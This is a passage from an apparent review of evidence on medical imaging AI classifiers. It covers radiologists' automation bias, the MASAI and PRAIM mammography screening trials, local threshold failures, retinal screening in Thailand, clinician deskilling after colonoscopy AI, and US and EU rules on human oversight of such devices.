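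The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but had almost no effect on their average accuracy. They improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

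To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds. If $q$ is a radiologist's probability without AI, $a$ is the AI's prediction and $p$ is the radiologist's probability after seeing it, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log\frac{P(a \mid Y=1)}{P(a \mid Y=0)} + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The weight $b$ applies to the AI's evidence and $d$ to the radiologist's own. Both would be 1 if the radiologist gave full weight to both sources of evidence. The estimates were 0.26 for $b$ and 0.88 for $d$, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

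Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, the radiologist gives it a probability of 20%, and a calibrated AI gives it 50%. The AI's prediction multiplies the base-rate odds by 9. If the prediction were entirely new evidence to the radiologist, they should move from 20% to 69%. With the estimated weights, they move only to 34%.

The AI's predictions cause harm because radiologists treat them as new evidence, even though both judgments are based on the same X-ray. Giving the predictions too little weight would make them less useful, but not harmful. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates 40%, while the AI gives 30% for the same shadow. Because the AI's figure is above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as further support and raises the estimate. But the AI's figure is lower than the radiologist's for the same shadow, which is a reason to lower the estimate. In cases where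 this mistake would be expected to move radiologists in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points.

Radiologists who give the AI too little weight on average can still be misled by its confident errors. In the same example, a radiologist whose initial estimate is 10% and who sees a wrong AI prediction of 95% would revise the estimate to about 36%.

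### Differences between radiologists

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of these radiologists and 15 findings. They measured error as the gap between a radiologist's probability and the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI on these errors ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, it ranged from a 5.6-point reduction to an 8.9-point increase.

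Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Neither did accuracy without AI, which the researchers measured on different cases from those used to measure the effect of AI. Using the same cases for both would have made the weakest radiologists appear to gain most, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will probably do better on a second attempt, with or without AI.

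This result is compatible with the mammography and aneurysm experiments, in which experience helped protect readers from wrong advice. Those experiments measured the effect of wrong advice separately, whereas most predictions in this one were close to the experts' opinion. The least experienced aneurysm readers also had at most a year of training in brain imaging, while half of the chest radiologists had more than six years of experience.

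The size of the AI's error did predict its effect:

| AI's error, in points | Change in radiologists' error, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | −0.7 |
| 20–40 | +1.5 |
| 40–60 | +3.6 |
| 60–80 | +6.6 |
| Over 80 | +16.8 |

The last row covers only 371 observations, and its 95% interval runs from 9.4 to 24.3. All of these errors were overestimates, so the AI gave a probability above 80% for a finding that the experts considered less than 20% likely.

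In the study by Yu and colleagues, the AI's overestimates did more harm than underestimates of the same size, whereas in the Nottingham experiment the harm came from missed cancers. The two studies used different measures, and Yu and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about how radiologists think, because the AI's error is related to how likely the finding was.

### Errors at a new hospital

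At a new hospital, a classifier may make high-confidence errors, mainly in one group of patients. Clinicians who learned to trust it elsewhere would have little reason to doubt it, because they learn the true diagnosis in only some cases and extra errors in a small group barely change the overall error rate.

Jabbour and colleagues directly tested errors concentrated in one group of patients. Their clinicians had some chance of noticing the pattern because a patient's age is easy to find out. Other patterns would be harder to see. For example, radiologists in a study by Yang and colleagues could barely guess a patient's race from an X-ray, but the study did not test whether they could correct a biased model's advice.

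Dratsch and colleagues came closest to testing learned trust, by starting with ten correct suggestions. Kim and colleagues similarly started with five correct examples. Neither experiment had a comparison group that began without them, so their effect is unknown. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of confident errors, but both the AI's training X-rays and the patients came from Stanford. None of these experiments followed clinicians from a hospital where a real classifier worked well to one where it did not, so the full argument about misplaced trust remains an inference.

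### Ways to reduce automation bias

In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays without AI and then read them again with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. However, they had not designed the comparison to test whether reading without AI first protects against wrong AI predictions, and they could have missed such an effect.

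Clinicians who form their own opinion first can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Reading without AI first may also take longer. The aneurysm readers, who looked at the AI's marks first, needed 136 seconds per scan instead of 179.

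Dratsch suggested in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that an AI could display the probability of each output. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw probabilities, but the AI still harmed their performance when it was uncertain. Probabilities alone are therefore not enough, though they could still be better than a yes or no. The experiment did not compare the two.

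**Hiding uncertain advice.** Agarwal and colleagues calculated from their data that the best choice for most cases was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and seldom a radiologist with AI. Sun and colleagues' routers make a similar choice. Both studies relied on past readings, and radiologists working under such a system might behave differently, for example by treating missing advice as a sign of a difficult case. Even if uncertain predictions were hidden, radiologists would still see confident errors, including the 371 observations with the largest harm.

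**Explaining the AI's weaknesses.** Before the experiment, Agarwal and colleagues told every radiologist how accurate the AI was on various findings and that it used only the X-ray, and showed them 50 examples of its output. The radiologists still misused its predictions, but there was no untrained comparison group, so we can't tell whether the training helped. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps hinted at a specific weakness. A written warning that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80 would better test whether explaining a weakness helps. At a new hospital, someone would have to discover the weakness before they could warn clinicians about it.

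Dratsch also proposed making clinicians feel accountable. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance to earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. This is limited evidence against the idea, because a small bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient.

### Differences from everyday practice

Disease is much more common in these experiments than in practice. In the Nottingham experiment, 40 of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in ordinary screening. Readers who expect many cancers may search harder than they would after hundreds of normal images. Wrong advice was also unusually common. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, which gave attentive radiologists a chance to become suspicious. Rare errors could be harder to catch, so the experiments may understate automation bias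 in some respects.

Mistakes in an experiment also don't harm patients or lead to lawsuits. This could make readers less careful, but it also removes legal worries that can make them follow an AI more closely. Two of the aneurysm readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Low effort may not have been a major problem in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, since the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed the same patients.

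People who know they are being studied may also work differently. Kim and colleagues did not tell the clinicians how they had designed the experiment, but the clinicians still knew they were in one. Most of these experiments involved only a few sessions. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists became better at using the AI as they saw more cases. Experiments this short also cannot show whether years of relying on AI would erode radiologists' skills.

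## Clinical trials and routine use

Experiments on clinicians last a few sessions, while trials and rollouts run for months or years in ordinary clinics and measure how well the software and clinicians perform together. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening in Europe, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Screening programmes can use a classifier's score to decide whether one radiologist is enough.

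### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each mammogram either to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara 1.7 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Transpara, a Dutch product, scores examinations from 1 to 10 on a scale that puts about a tenth of examinations at each score.

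- With a score below 10, one radiologist read the mammogram.
- With a score of 10, two radiologists read it.
- For the highest 1% of scores, radiologists also had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists were supposed to display only after they had read the images. The software determined how many people read each mammogram, but at least one radiologist read every one, and radiologists made all recall decisions. The software failed on 342 examinations, which went to standard reading.

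The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
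| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and the interval cancer rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

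The gain in sensitivity comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338 / 420 with AI and 262 / 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this mismatch, but many of the extra cancers would probably have gone undetected until the next screening round, and some might never have caused symptoms, so finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the least aggressive in-situ cancers did not increase, which suggests that most of the extra detection was useful.

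MASAI tested the score, the marks and the recall instruction as a package, so nobody can tell which of them produced the gain.

### The PRAIM study

In Germany, radiologists chose when to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women. Their mammograms were taken on machines from five manufacturers and read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Vara, which employs some of the researchers, supplied the software. The software follows the approach that Leibig and colleagues tested on stored mammograms, but leaves every decision to radiologists.

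The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but every mammogram still had two readers. The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these mammograms unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert.

Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the examinations read with and without AI were not comparable. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had to change their planned analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. They estimated that likelihood from the pair of radiologists and the software's prediction.

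| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This result depends heavily on the adjustment, which more than doubled the difference in detection and reversed the difference in recalls. Several alternative analyses produced similar results, but a randomized trial like MASAI does not need such a correction. In-situ cancers accounted for more than half of the additional detection, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in this study than in MASAI.

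The safety net gives direct evidence of radiologists correcting their decisions. They accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

The evidence on the normal tag is less reassuring. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group, where the rate was about 1.8 times as high. Automation bias could explain the lower rate in the AI group, since radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But there were few cancers in either group, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. They also recalled slightly more of the women tagged normal in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which does not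 suggest careless reading.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed could not be included in that calculation, because the study followed some women for as little as 200 days. It is therefore stronger evidence for reducing the number of readings than for eliminating reading altogether.

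PRAIM is also imperfect evidence about frozen classifiers because Vara updated the underlying models three times during the study, though never with study data, and monitored their predictions throughout.

### What trials can measure

A trial can show benefits that a retrospective test cannot. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored three-dimensional mammograms. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the software scored as high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Radiologists had already found all of those cancers without AI, so the software could not improve on their detection by this measure. In the MASAI trial, where radiologists used the scores to decide which women to recall, cancer detection rose by 29%.

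Retrospective tests are better at showing where a classifier fails because they can run the same software on every image and compare its errors by machine, hospital and patient group. MASAI did not run the software on the control group. Its published sensitivity results cover age, breast density and type of cancer. PRAIM found 12% to 23% higher detection in every subgroup by age, breast density and whether the woman had attended before, but did not compare sites or manufacturers.

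Even a very large trial has few missed cancers at each site. If MASAI's 175 interval cancers were spread evenly over four sites and two groups, each group would have about 22 per site. An increase from 22 to 33 at one site could easily be due to chance, and it would barely change the overall rate.

The trials also cover few settings. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI in early 2026 as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. MASAI used one manufacturer's mammography machines and 16 radiologists. Vara had set its thresholds on earlier data representative of German screening. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, compared AI plus one radiologist with two radiologists and found 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls, according to Eisemann and colleagues. These results are good evidence for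 similar screening programmes with similar machines, but weaker evidence for a hospital with one reader per mammogram or a machine whose images get lower scores. In the Swiss study described earlier, the same threshold flagged far fewer mammograms from Philips machines than from Siemens ones. Under a rule like MASAI's, a shift of that size would mean that far fewer women's mammograms get a second reader.

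A software update can also change whose mammograms get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers the two were about equal, at 45.0% and 44.5%. The newer version looks better, but MASAI's randomized comparison did not include it.

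### Thresholds in London

A rollout in London shows how a threshold can fail even when the classifier still ranks patients well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests of Google's mammography software. The first used 115,973 stored examinations from five British screening services. In the second, the software ran silently on 9,266 new examinations at 12 sites belonging to two of those services, so its results did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using its older images.

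| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, but the software would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first reader did. The researchers noticed this within about two weeks, because they could calculate the recall rate without knowing the diagnoses. They wanted the software's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. A new threshold achieved this at one service, but at the other the gap was still more than five points.

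New equipment was probably part of the cause. On the stored images, the software recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those examined on an older one. The original thresholds came from images about eight years old, and human readers had also become more selective since then.

Two months of monitoring could not show whether the software was fair to different groups of women, because the new examinations included only 73 cancers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues estimate that checking fairness requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in each group.

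Silent tests protect patients from a bad threshold, but they do not show how clinicians would respond to the software. A study at Northwell Health in the United States ran an Aidoc tool on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels in the head while radiologists worked without its results. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports that the software had a sensitivity of 84.6% for aneurysms, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists. The figures imply 195 scans with an aneurysm, of which the software flagged 165 and radiologists reported 140. The 195 include only scans where the software or the radiologists found an aneurysm. Any aneurysms that both missed are left out, so both sensitivities are probably too high.

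The software could have added 55 cases, but it missed 30 that radiologists found. The combined benefit would be smaller if radiologists overlooked some of those 30 after seeing the software's negative result, as readers in the Nottingham mammography experiment did with cancers that software had missed.

### A test before rollout in New York

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested Transpara before giving the software to its radiologists. Many of the center's patients have had breast cancer or are at high risk of it. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) covers the results, which Sarah Eskreis-Winkler presented at the RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025.

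The team chose four groups of 200 mammograms: cancers that radiologists had found, cancers they had missed, and healthy women with and without earlier breast-conserving treatment. The vendor's benchmark was an elevated score for more than 90% of detected cancers. The software met it by giving 92% an elevated score (73% high and 19% intermediate).

The classifier's performance looks worse when the location of its marks is also considered. Only about 80% of these cancers had both an elevated score and a mark in the right place. A radiologist who checks a wrong mark may dismiss it as a false alarm and still miss the cancer. Of the cancers that radiologists had missed, 36% got a high score.

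Eskreis-Winkler warned that performance may fall short of published results, especially at centers with many women who have had breast-conserving treatment. This is plausible because surgery and radiation change the breast's appearance, but the article gives no separate figures for these women. MASAI also included women with a history of breast cancer, but it took place in a programme that mainly screens the general population, so its results provide little evidence about performance at a clinic where such patients are common.

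### Retinal screening in Thailand

A Google program for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, could not read many of the photographs taken in Thailand because their quality was too poor. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, and each one took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

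This could not have been predicted from an earlier test on Thai patients, because all 25,326 images in that test were gradable. Leaving out poor images makes sense when measuring diagnostic accuracy, but the test then can't measure how often a clinic will get no answer.

Rejecting a poor image is a form of abstention, and it is sensible if the classifier would otherwise guess. But the clinics had no specialist available to take the rejected cases. Patients had to visit another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses sometimes saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and considered the extra visit unnecessary. Deferral benchmarks usually assign each case to a clinician immediately and count whether the answer is right, so they don't measure the delay or the extra travel.

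The problem also occurs outside Thailand. In an American comparison reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer.

The program performed well when it had usable images. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The program gave its result immediately, and a retina specialist checked every image afterwards as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the program's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%, with almost the same specificity (95.4% and 95.5%). The study excluded people who could not have both eyes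 photographed. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, some because of an ungradable image or poor eyesight.

The program stayed in use after the field study. By October 2024 it had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, and Google was licensing it to partners in India and Thailand, according to HIT Consultant.

### Skills after months of using AI

Human oversight also depends on clinicians still being able to find disease without the software. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video while the doctor moves the camera. Colonoscopy differs from classifying a stored image because a doctor who searches less thoroughly may never bring a polyp into view.

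*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopy in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

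The drop remained after adjustment for differences between patients, but other factors may explain some of it. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

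| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly worse afterwards. The trial cannot rule out a small decline, and three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps after AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss may be temporary, but it would still matter in a hospital that uses AI every day and relies on its doctors to notice when the software fails.

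Such an effect could also distort trials. Budzyń and colleagues asked whether AI had looked better in earlier colonoscopy trials partly because doctors who used it became worse without it. The same question applies to MASAI, where radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI. If using AI made them less thorough in their other sessions, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the benefit of AI would look too large. There is no direct evidence that this happened. A simple first check would be to compare the control group's detection rate with the same radiologists' results from before the trial began in April 2021.

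## What US and EU rules require

In the United States and the European Union, a company needs permission from a regulator or auditor to sell a diagnostic classifier, and often needs it again after changing the software. It can supply the same software to another hospital without new permission, as long as the patients there fall within the approved use. The rules therefore require new permission mainly when the product changes, whereas most of the accuracy losses in earlier sections came from changes in patients and machines.

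### Why American devices stay fixed

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices in the United States. Most imaging classifiers receive a 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk go through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Under all three routes, the maker normally has to make a new submission before significantly modifying the device, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

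A change to a cleared device generally needs a new FDA clearance if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network usually could have that effect, and so could setting a new decision threshold, as with qXR in Uganda.

This rule ensures that doctors use the product the FDA reviewed. It also discourages fixes, because a maker that finds its threshold unsuitable for one brand of scanner has to weigh the benefit of changing it against the cost and delay of a submission.

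### Updates agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker carry out specified updates without a new submission for each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. A description of each planned modification.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with the results it must achieve.
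3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications.

Suppose a mammography program flags too few of the women scanned on one manufacturer's machines, as in the Swiss study. A plan could commit the program's maker to collecting images with known diagnoses from each new type of machine, choosing a threshold that reaches 85% sensitivity, and releasing it only if specificity stays above 90% on separate images. Hospitals would then get the new threshold without another FDA review. Changing the program to detect a different disease would require a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which modifications need a new submission.

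A plan can also allow updates that differ from site to site, so US law doesn't prevent local thresholds. But manufacturers don't have to submit a plan, and a hospital can't make them write one.

The FDA expects the data used to test an update to represent the patients for whom the device is intended. In a separate draft from January 2025, it recommended that makers of AI devices report performance for relevant subgroups and describe where their test data came from. Few devices on the US market come with such figures. Both FDA documents are guidance and do not bind makers, but a maker that ignores them can expect questions during review.

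Even complete figures would describe the maker's test sites and not a new hospital with a different scanner.

### American monitoring after release

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure and evaluate the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in everyday use, following a discussion by its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024. The request does not require anyone to monitor performance. According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA asked which measures to use and over what period, and what methods and infrastructure, including review by human experts, hospitals and manufacturers would need.

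Makers have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries. These rules work better for a broken pump than for a classifier that misses a tumour, because the software still runs normally and the doctor may miss the tumour too. If the cancer appears two years later, perhaps nobody will connect it with the software.

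### Two European laws

European makers of imaging classifiers must follow two laws. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires clinical evidence, surveillance after release and reports of serious incidents. Most diagnostic software also needs a review by a notified body, an organization that a member state designates to assess products. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if it needs a notified body's review, as the vast majority of AI devices do.

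*Article 14* of the AI Act deals with human oversight. The maker has to design the system so that the person overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

Article 14 also requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but it has no such rule for diagnoses. A hospital can therefore rely on one reader per image without breaching the article.

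The maker can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the hospital's duties, and other articles set out the rest of the maker's:

| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Makes oversight possible and specifies any measures the hospital has to take | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
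| Information | States the system's accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | Follows the instructions for use |
| Data | Trains and tests on data suited to the intended patients and setting | Ensures that input data are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them |
| After release | Collects and analyses performance data | Monitors the system on the basis of the instructions and keeps logs for at least six months |
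| Suspected danger | Corrects, withdraws or recalls the system | Suspends use and informs the maker or distributor and the authority |

How much monitoring a hospital must do depends on the instructions. If they require a weekly count of alerts for every machine, the hospital has to do it, but if they include only a general duty to watch for problems, it could comply without calculating anything. The duty on input data is also narrow, because a hospital controls how it sets up its scanners but not which patients fall ill.

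A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties for it. Refitting the small classifier on top of a frozen encoder could count as such a modification, although it is one of the few repairs a hospital can make itself.

### Which dates apply

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for them by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The current timetable is:

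| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Since February 2025 | Makers and hospitals have to support their staff's understanding of AI |
| By 2 August 2027 | The Commission specifies where equivalent device rules can limit duties under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to medical devices, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

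Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A maker that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

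The Omnibus also softened the duty on staff training, which no longer requires a guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge. It lets hospitals process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary and other data would not do, but it does not require them to look for bias. This removes one legal obstacle to the subgroup audits described earlier, but the shortage of patients in small groups remains.

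The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the 2028 date only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a classifier that stays frozen will be exempt. The exemption depends on when the first copy of a model went on sale. A company could sell its first copy in June 2028 and install an identical one at a new hospital in 2035 without meeting Article 14, and the hospital would have no duties under Article 26 for that copy. This gives makers a reason to leave old software unchanged, even where a new version would suit new patients better.

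Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection in August 2030. Many European hospitals are public, but it is unclear whether all of them count as public authorities for this purpose.

The timetable could change again because the EU is still negotiating a revision of its medical device rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act as part of that revision. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this approach in the Omnibus deal of May 2026. However, several member states support limiting the AI Act for devices, according to a June progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

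Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament will vote on the revision in December 2026. The Council's report gave early 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position, so the December vote may be in committee. Either way, Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on a text before the rules changed.

### What a duty to oversee can achieve

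Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals more directly than US law with the risk that a clinician follows wrong advice. But a hospital could comply and still catch few errors, because the article doesn't explicitly require a classifier to flag doubtful cases or display a confidence score. If a product returns only a yes or no, a doctor can override it but has to find the errors unaided. Even a confidence score would not reveal every error, since classifiers make some errors with high confidence.

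A doctor would also find it hard to notice a fall in accuracy. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 screening mammograms a year, 60 of which show cancer. If the software's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, it misses six more cancers a year, and the radiologist can notice only those they spot unaided or someone else finds. In London, researchers calculated the recall rate for each service and so discovered within about two weeks that the thresholds were wrong. The hospital's duty to monitor could lead to the same kind of check, but only if someone is responsible for doing it.

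Another gap is how much time overseers must have. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for them, which could include time, but it also leaves hospitals free to organize their own resources. The law sets no minimum reading time or limit on the number of cases, so it provides no standard for judging whether radiologists in the German screening study spent long enough on mammograms tagged as normal.

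The rule on automation bias is the hardest to test. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on makers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that authorities will struggle to enforce a duty concerning awareness. The experiments support the first point, since radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study misused the AI's predictions even after learning how accurate it was. Being aware of a general tendency does not help a doctor decide which prediction to doubt.

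*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that no clear standard exists for when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough. One could measure the effectiveness of oversight directly by mixing cases with known wrong predictions into routine work and counting how many the readers correct. The law does not require such a test, which would have to protect real patients, for example by using old images.

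### The case for the present approach

Fixed products have the advantage that evidence about them stays relevant. MASAI tested one version of Transpara, and a hospital using that version in a similar programme can expect broadly similar results. If every hospital retrained its own copy, none could rely on the trial, and a hospital with few cases could easily make its copy worse.

Compulsory local testing would also be hardest on small hospitals. As calculated in the section on labelling, a hospital needs 246 cancers to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five points. A hospital that screens 5,000 women a year, with 6 cancers per 1,000, would need more than eight years to find that many. The maker can combine results from many such hospitals, which is a good reason to give it the main duty to collect performance data. But pooled results help a particular hospital only if the maker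 also compares sites and machines.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In MASAI, screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. If that result held elsewhere, a programme screening 100,000 women a year would miss about 140 more cancers at screening for each year it waited, although it would catch some of them at the next round and others might never have caused harm. Where specialists are scarce, as in parts of Thailand, patients may wait a long time for any diagnosis without the software. According to the Council's report, structural problems in the existing device rules have led to shortages and withdrawals of products and harmed the quality of care. That finding covers devices of every kind, so it shows that regulation can have these effects but not how large they are for imaging software.

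Part of the dispute over the AI Act is whether its rules duplicate existing ones. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, gives the example of pathology software for detecting cancer. The device rules already require its maker to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product, and the association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful safety check. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* replies that moving devices out of the main part of the Act would leave them labelled high-risk but without meaningful obligations.

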